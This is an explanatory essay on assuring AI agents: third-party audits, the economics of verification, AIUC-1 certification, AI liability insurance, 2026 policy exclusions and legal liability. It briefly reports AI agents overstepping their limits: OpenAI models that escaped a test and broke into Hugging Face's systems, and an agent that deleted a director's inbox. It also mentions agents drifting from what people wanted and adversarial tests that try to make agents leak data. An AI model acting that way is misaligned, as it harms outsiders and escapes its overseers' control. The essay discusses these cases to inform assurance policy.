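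Government evaluators don't depend on fees from developers, and a law can give them access that METR has to negotiate. They can use classified information about threats, and under the SAFE AI Act their findings could lead the Commerce Secretary to block a release. The British and American government institutes that test models before release have found safety problems that developers then fixed. The main drawbacks are the shortage of skilled staff and the chance that a government will press its own evaluators to approve a model it wants.

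There is also a reasonable case against requiring audits for now. There is no agreed standard for what counts as safe enough, so a legal duty could produce a checklist that every developer learns to pass. Auditors who work for several developers could spread trade secrets between them. The public may take a clean report as a guarantee, much as people expect a financial audit to rule out fraud when auditors promise much less. If every developer needed an audit next year, there probably wouldn't be enough competent auditors.

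Those are good reasons to start with modest requirements, but voluntary audits also have a serious weakness. A careless developer can decline an audit and still make the same safety claims as a careful one that pays for an audit and exposes its mistakes. METR could correct the impression left by Anthropic's August report because Anthropic let it read the private version. A developer with more to hide could have refused that access.

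## Insurance and standards for AI agents: how a market for assurance forms

Careful developers pay for audits that careless ones can skip, so the amount of checking depends on what it costs and who gains from it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) is a theoretical paper about an economy in which AI makes work much cheaper to produce but not much cheaper to check. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work.)

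### The cost to automate and the cost to verify

The cost to automate is what it costs for an AI agent to do a task. In the model it equals

H / (K × (A + P)),

where H is the complexity of the task, K is computing power, A is public knowledge and P is private data. More computing power or more knowledge makes every task cheaper to automate.

The cost to verify is what it costs for a person to check the result:

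w × t / S,

where w is the expert's wage, t is the time before a mistake becomes apparent and S is the expert's experience. A compiler reveals some coding errors in milliseconds, while a bad investment can take years to go wrong. Experienced people can foresee problems sooner, but they also charge more. If one expert has twice the experience of another and earns three times as much, verification by the better expert costs 50% more.

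A firm automates a task when the agent costs less than a worker. It can afford to verify the result when checking costs less than its budget for that task. These two conditions give four regimes, shown here with invented numbers for an economy of 100 equally important tasks.

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone: 35 tasks | Runaway risk zone: 25 tasks |
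| Expensive to automate | Human artisan zone: 15 tasks | Pure tacit zone: 25 tasks |

The measurability gap is the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify. In the table, it is 60% − 50% = 10%. Catalini and colleagues treat this gap as the economy's central measure of risk, but it can understate the problem. The table has 25 tasks in the runaway risk zone, yet the gap is only 10 percentage points because it subtracts the 15 artisan tasks. The number of tasks in the runaway risk zone seems the better measure.

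Firms still have a reason to use agents in that zone, because they save on wages at once, while the mistakes appear later and often harm someone else. Catalini and colleagues call this harm a "Trojan Horse" externality (an externality is a cost that falls on people outside the transaction). Measured output rises, but some of it contains errors nobody has noticed.

They also expect human oversight to weaken over time. Junior staff learn to judge work by doing routine tasks, so automating those tasks leaves fewer people who can check the difficult ones. Experts who correct an AI's work produce the data that trains it to replace them. Agents that pursue measurable targets can also drift from what people wanted, with fewer people able to notice.

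Catalini and colleagues cite a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. That fits the prediction about junior staff, but it doesn't show that the next generation will be worse at checking. They also think realistic simulations could replace some of the lost practice.

### Does verification have to take human time?

The model assumes that verification will still depend on human time while automation gets cheaper with computing power. That assumption is already wrong for some work. Con-leche checked the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a little over three minutes, and people had to read only about twenty lines, plus any definitions they didn't already trust. Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI checking another AI may miss the same errors, as code reviewers often do, but a proof checker's result doesn't depend on an AI's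 judgment.

The human cost of a substitute is mostly fixed. Suppose people spend F hours writing a specification and designing the checks for N outputs, and the checks send a share e of the outputs to a person, who spends h hours on each. The human time per output is

F / N + e × h.

If preparation takes 200 hours and a person spends ten minutes on each of 1% of 100,000 outputs, the total time averages about 13 seconds per output. Reading every output would take ten minutes each, about 45 times as long. Sampling has a similar advantage, since the sample doesn't have to grow with the number of outputs.

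However, the formula leaves out the mistakes the checks miss, and faster computers don't help when outcomes take time to appear. A doctor still has to wait to learn whether prednisone has weakened a patient's bones. The assumption therefore looks too pessimistic for mathematics and well-specified code, but reasonable for medicine, business strategy and much ordinary software. Catalini and colleagues allow for tools that make agents' behaviour easier to check, so their forecast depends on how widely such tools spread.

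### The market for lemons

Buyers who can't check a product can't tell which sellers deserve a higher price. George Akerlof described this problem in a 1970 paper on used cars, where bad cars are called "lemons."

Suppose half the vendors of a customer-service agent are careful and half are careless. The figures are per month.

| | Careful vendor | Careless vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the agent if it made no mistakes | $1,100 | $1,100 |
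| Cost of its mistakes to the buyer | $100 | $700 |
| What it is really worth | $1,000 | $400 |
| Vendor's cost of providing it | $800 | $300 |

A buyer who can't tell careful vendors from careless ones will pay at most the average value of their agents, $700. Careful vendors would lose $100 on every sale at that price, so they leave. Once buyers realise that only careless vendors remain, they pay no more than $400. Nobody sells the careful vendors' agents, even though they were worth $200 more than they cost to provide.

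This doesn't happen in every market with some bad sellers. If at least two thirds of the vendors were careful, the average value would be $800 or more and the careful vendors could stay. Buyers can also learn from experience when mistakes are frequent and easy to see, but they learn much less about a failure that happens once in several years.

### Certificates, warranties and liability

A certificate solves the problem if careful vendors find it worth buying and careless ones don't. Suppose it costs $100 a month and buyers pay $1,000 for a certified agent. A careful vendor makes a $100 profit after paying for the certificate. A careless vendor that passes can charge $600 more than before, so applying is worthwhile if its chance of passing is above one in six.

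If auditors passed 65% of careless vendors, the same share of over-limit pollution readings that Gujarat's client-paid auditors passed, a careless vendor would gain an average of $390 by applying. A fee high enough to deter it would also drive out careful vendors, who can afford at most $200. Since no fee would keep out only the careless vendors, the certificate would have to become stricter.

Under a warranty that makes the vendor pay for every mistake, the buyer can pay $1,100 without knowing whether the vendor is careful. At that price, a careful vendor makes $200 and a careless one makes $100. The careless vendor would make more by becoming careful, since that costs $500 and saves $600 in payouts. Legal liability has the same effect if injured people can prove their losses and collect.

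A warranty is worth little if the vendor goes bankrupt or caps what it will pay. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS. Under such a cap, a customer who paid $1,100 a month would recover at most $13,200 of a $200,000 loss caused by a mistake. OpenAI and several rivals do promise to cover customers against some intellectual property claims.

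Insurance can make a small vendor's promise believable, but it has a lemons problem of its own. An insurer that can't tell careful vendors from careless ones would have to charge both a premium equal to the average loss, $400. The careful vendor would then lose $100 a month and leave, while the careless one would make $400. Economists call this adverse selection. Insurance also creates moral hazard, meaning that people take less care once somebody else pays for their mistakes. To avoid both problems, an insurer needs evidence about the agents it covers.

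### AIUC-1

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up, tries to supply both the evidence and the insurance. Fortune (2025) reported that it launched in July 2025 with a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1, audits against that standard, and liability cover priced according to how safe the agent is.

The standard has more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. The testers try to make an agent leak data, invent facts or misuse its tools. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* reports that the tests include attacks by human testers and more than 5,000 adversarial scenarios, many of them variations on the same attacks. (Mindgard sells testing of this kind.) A certificate lasts a year, with new technical tests every quarter.

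The 5,000 scenarios are attacks that somebody chose, so they test for known weaknesses more than everyday mistakes. Passing them therefore doesn't put a 0.06% upper bound on the agent's error rate in use, as passing 5,000 random cases would.

Several organisations take part. The vendor chooses an accredited auditor, which collects evidence and writes the report. Schellman was the first such auditor, and BSI, the British standards body, also audits companies' policies and operational controls. AIUC wrote the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests and issues the certificates, according to Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. (Mindgard instead gives the auditor responsibility for the tests.)

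Zeltser, a security executive, points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent". The vendor decides which agent to certify, with which tools and data, so a customer may be using something the audit didn't cover. Vendors can meet some controls on safety and social effects with documents alone. Mindgard adds that AIUC has published no procedure for certified agents that fail a quarterly test.

Zeltser's main concern is that AIUC profits from both the certificate and the insurance it leads to. He compares AIUC to credit rating agencies, whose inflated ratings of the companies that paid them contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they lose money if they certify a dangerous agent that leads to claims.

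That is an advantage over an auditor who bears none of the losses, but a limited one, because AIUC isn't a licensed insurer. Mindgard explains that AIUC designs and prices the cover, while a partner such as Beazley issues the policy and pays the claims. AIUC earns a commission, which may rise when losses are low. It has little to lose when a certified agent that it doesn't insure causes harm, or when the people harmed never make a claim.

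In October 2026 AIUC announced a joint certification with the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the body behind SOC 2 (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). This could reduce the concentration of roles if the institute takes over some of them, such as accrediting the auditors.

### Who is insured and for what

ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, was the first company with an insurance policy backed by AIUC-1. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that the policy covers what its voice agents do when customers use them. In August 2026 Lovable became the first certified platform for coding agents, with underwriting from the Lloyd's insurance market (Stan, 2026, *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*).

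AIUC offers up to $50 million of cover per customer. Its public materials mention invented facts, intellectual property infringement and data leaks. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 26 insurance products and exclusions with a list of 55 threats. By its count, AIUC claims to cover 44 of the threats, more than any other product.

Leung and colleagues based that count on marketing, treating a threat as covered if public materials named it or used a broad enough phrase. They warn that the outcome of an actual claim depends on the contract, including its exclusions and limits. Insurers generally don't publish those contracts, so a customer should ask to read the exclusions before relying on the number 44.

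There is also no public evidence yet that certified agents cost insurers less. As of June, there were no published figures on how losses develop over time for any of the AI-specific products in the study, and AIUC had been selling cover for less than two years. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell how much AIUC's policies have paid in claims, if anything.

Other insurers offer narrower products. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold cover that pays when a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level. Armilla AI (2026) offers up to $25 million for general AI liability. According to CSIS, AXA XL covers some risks for companies that run their own generative models, but not for those that use a service such as ChatGPT. An insurer can examine a model more easily when the customer controls it, but most businesses pay for access to models that other companies control.

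### The 2026 exclusions

While these specialists add cover for AI, other insurers are preparing to exclude it from ordinary policies. Most businesses carry commercial general liability insurance, which pays when they injure someone, damage property or commit certain other wrongs, such as defamation. Older policies typically don't mention AI, so insurers may have to pay for a risk they never priced. They call this "silent" cover.

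The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced three optional AI exclusions that took effect in January 2026 (Insurance Journal, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026).

| Form | Harm from generative AI that it excludes |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
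| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under separate cover for products and completed work |

Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), form CG 40 48, is short and broad. It removes cover for injury "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines as a system trained on data that can create content or responses. If a company's AI wrote a defamatory advertisement, the insurer could refuse to pay. The form makes no exception for an advertisement that a person had checked, so human review wouldn't necessarily restore the cover.

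If an agent refunds customers too much money, the loss is purely financial, and general liability policies don't normally cover it, with or without the new forms. The company would need professional or technology liability cover, and insurers are restricting some of that too. W. R. Berkley wrote an exclusion for several kinds of professional and directors' policies. It applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an insurer might refuse a claim merely because the person suing alleges that AI was involved.

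CSIS cites a report by The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI, and counts more than 60 insurers that filed such requests in 2026. CSIS concludes that insurers are regulating AI "by withdrawal". That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because approval only gives an insurer permission to use an exclusion. AIG obtained that permission but said it had no current plans to use it. In July an executive at Verisk, the parent of the Insurance Services Office, told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting the forms.

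The exclusions could still help the specialist market, because a company that loses silent cover has a reason to buy explicit cover. Cyber insurance grew in a similar way over about 20 years. AIUC has an obvious interest in this outcome. Its report *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, with co-authors from Anthropic and OpenAI among others, argues that AI cover with limits in the billions is possible by 2030 if the industry coordinates. The report also estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in silent cover. Rosanes notes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that some people in the industry think such warnings are overstated.

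### When an audit pays for itself

Suppose an insured company's agent takes 10,000 actions a month, 0.1% of them are wrong, and each wrong action costs $500. The insurer expects 10 errors and $5,000 in claims. An audit that costs the insurer $2,000 a month and halves the errors saves $2,500 in claims, for a net gain of $500.

The audit is worth its price only if it prevents at least 40% of the errors and errors are common enough. If only 0.05% of the actions were wrong, halving that rate would save $1,250, and the insurer would do better to skip the audit and pay the claims.

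An insurer has better reasons than most software buyers to commission a strict audit. The insurer pays when the auditor misses something, and it sees reports and claims from many companies, so it can learn which auditors find real problems. It could also assign the auditor itself, as the researchers did in Gujarat, whereas under AIUC-1 the vendor chooses the auditor.

It is hard for an insurer to know that an audit halves the errors. To estimate that, it needs claims from similar agents with and without the audit. Public incident reports are a poor substitute, though they suggest that the risks insurers focus on don't match what goes wrong. Leung and colleagues describe a companion study of 3,054 AI incidents in which deepfake fraud was the most frequent recent problem, yet only three insurance products explicitly covered it. Seven covered model drift, a gradual loss of accuracy, which didn't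 appear in the incidents at all. Drift may be missing because it attracts less publicity than fraud.

### One model, many policyholders

Insurance depends on most policyholders having small claims or none when a few have very large ones. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies like the one above, and each has a 1% chance per month of a serious malfunction that makes 5% of its agent's actions wrong. Each malfunction would cause 500 errors and a loss of $250,000.

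If the malfunctions are independent, about 10 companies have one in a typical month and the insurer pays about $2.5 million for them. The number of companies affected would exceed 20 in fewer than one month in 500. If all the companies instead use the same model, and the malfunction comes from a faulty update to it, the average monthly cost is still $2.5 million, but the insurer pays nothing for malfunctions in 99 months out of 100 and $250 million in the other month.

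Even partial overlap matters a great deal. If malfunctions at any two companies have a correlation of 0.1, the formula used earlier for AI judges gives

1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.1) ≈ 10.

The insurer's risk is spread only as widely as if it had about 10 independent customers instead of 1,000. Signing up more companies that use the same model would barely help.

Leung and colleagues consider this the one really new problem in insuring AI, and found no public product that covers it across many policyholders. They describe the possible loss as unbounded, but an insurer can cap its own loss by limiting each policy. With a limit of $100,000 per policy, the faulty update would cost the insurer $100 million, and the companies would bear the other $150 million.

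Companies could use models from different developers, which would help to the extent that the models fail differently. Insurers could share the risk through a pool, or investors could take it on through a catastrophe bond, which pays out after a defined event. Nobody has agreed how to define that event for AI, and a bond that pays when a model goes offline would not cover losses from a model that stays online and gives bad answers. Governments have backed private insurers against terrorism and nuclear accidents, and CSIS wants the United States to prepare something similar for AI. It acknowledges that a nuclear accident is easier to identify than a model failure spread across thousands of businesses.

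### Who is liable when nobody read the work

A company generally can't escape responsibility for its AI's output by showing that no employee read it. When Air Canada's chatbot misled a passenger, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for the information on its website and ordered it to pay CAD 812 in compensation.

More complicated products involve more possible defendants. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* considers StrongDM, whose team relies on tests instead of reading its code. If a hidden error let an intruder in, a customer might blame the engineers who designed the process, the company that sold the product or the developer of the model. The essay argues that existing legal rules assume somebody looked at the work.

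That seems too strong for the company that sold the product, because its promises to the customer don't depend on who wrote the code. A negligence claim is harder to predict because a court would have to decide whether the company took reasonable care, and there is no settled standard for how much testing makes up for not reading the code. Good test records would probably help the company, but skipping both reading and testing would be hard to defend.

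Contracts may matter more than either question. The Stanford essay notes that software sellers still use disclaimers from when people wrote and reviewed every line. It suggests replacing them with a warranty tied to test results, but adds that no company had offered one and that insurers had no category for software that isn't written and reviewed that way. AIUC's certification of Lovable is a step towards creating such a category.

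It can also be hard to establish what happened. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* describes how an agent called OpenClaw deleted a Meta director's inbox, and how difficult it was to reconstruct what the agent had done and why. Without a reliable log, the customer can blame the agent, the developer can blame the customer's settings, and two insurers can each argue that the other should pay.

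People harmed by an AI agent are in the weakest position when they have no contract with the company behind it. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to CSIS, Hugging Face had little explicit leverage when it asked for the agents' logs and $100 million worth of computing power, because it had no contract with OpenAI. Warranties don't protect outsiders like Hugging Face, so the law has to make the AI company liable if that company is to bear the cost. But a liable firm with only $1 million can't pay for $50 million of harm, which is the main argument for requiring companies to carry insurance.

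### Do insurers reduce risk or only price it?

Catalini expects taking responsibility for AI's work to become a business in itself, which he calls "liability as a service". He told MIT Sloan that companies that can understand and underwrite the risks "will be the ones that profit" (Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI*). If he is right, those companies would also have a reason to make agents safer.

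Insurers have some history of developing safety standards and tests. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and its codes still shape American buildings. Car insurers funded the institute whose crash tests have influenced vehicle design for decades.

Cyber insurance is a less encouraging example. A 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, summarised by CSIS, concluded that cyber insurers mostly failed to improve security. The insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked shallow questions and enforced their requirements inconsistently. They also reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably helped finance more attacks.

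The audit example shows how this can happen even when insurers are competent. Suppose the $2,000 audit prevents only 30% of the errors. The insurer would save $1,500 in claims and lose $500 overall, so a rival that skipped the audit could offer a lower price. But if each error also cost some outsider an unrecoverable $300, preventing three errors would be worth $2,400 in total, more than the audit costs. The insurer would still have no reason to pay for the audit, even though it had priced its own risk correctly.

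Making companies liable for the outsiders' losses would change that calculation, because the insurer would then save the full $2,400. Better data would help insurers identify the audits that already pay for themselves. Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to require standard reports of AI incidents instead of waiting for insurers to collect them. The most useful addition to the data on AIUC-1 would be a comparison of insurance claims from certified and uncertified agents doing similar work.
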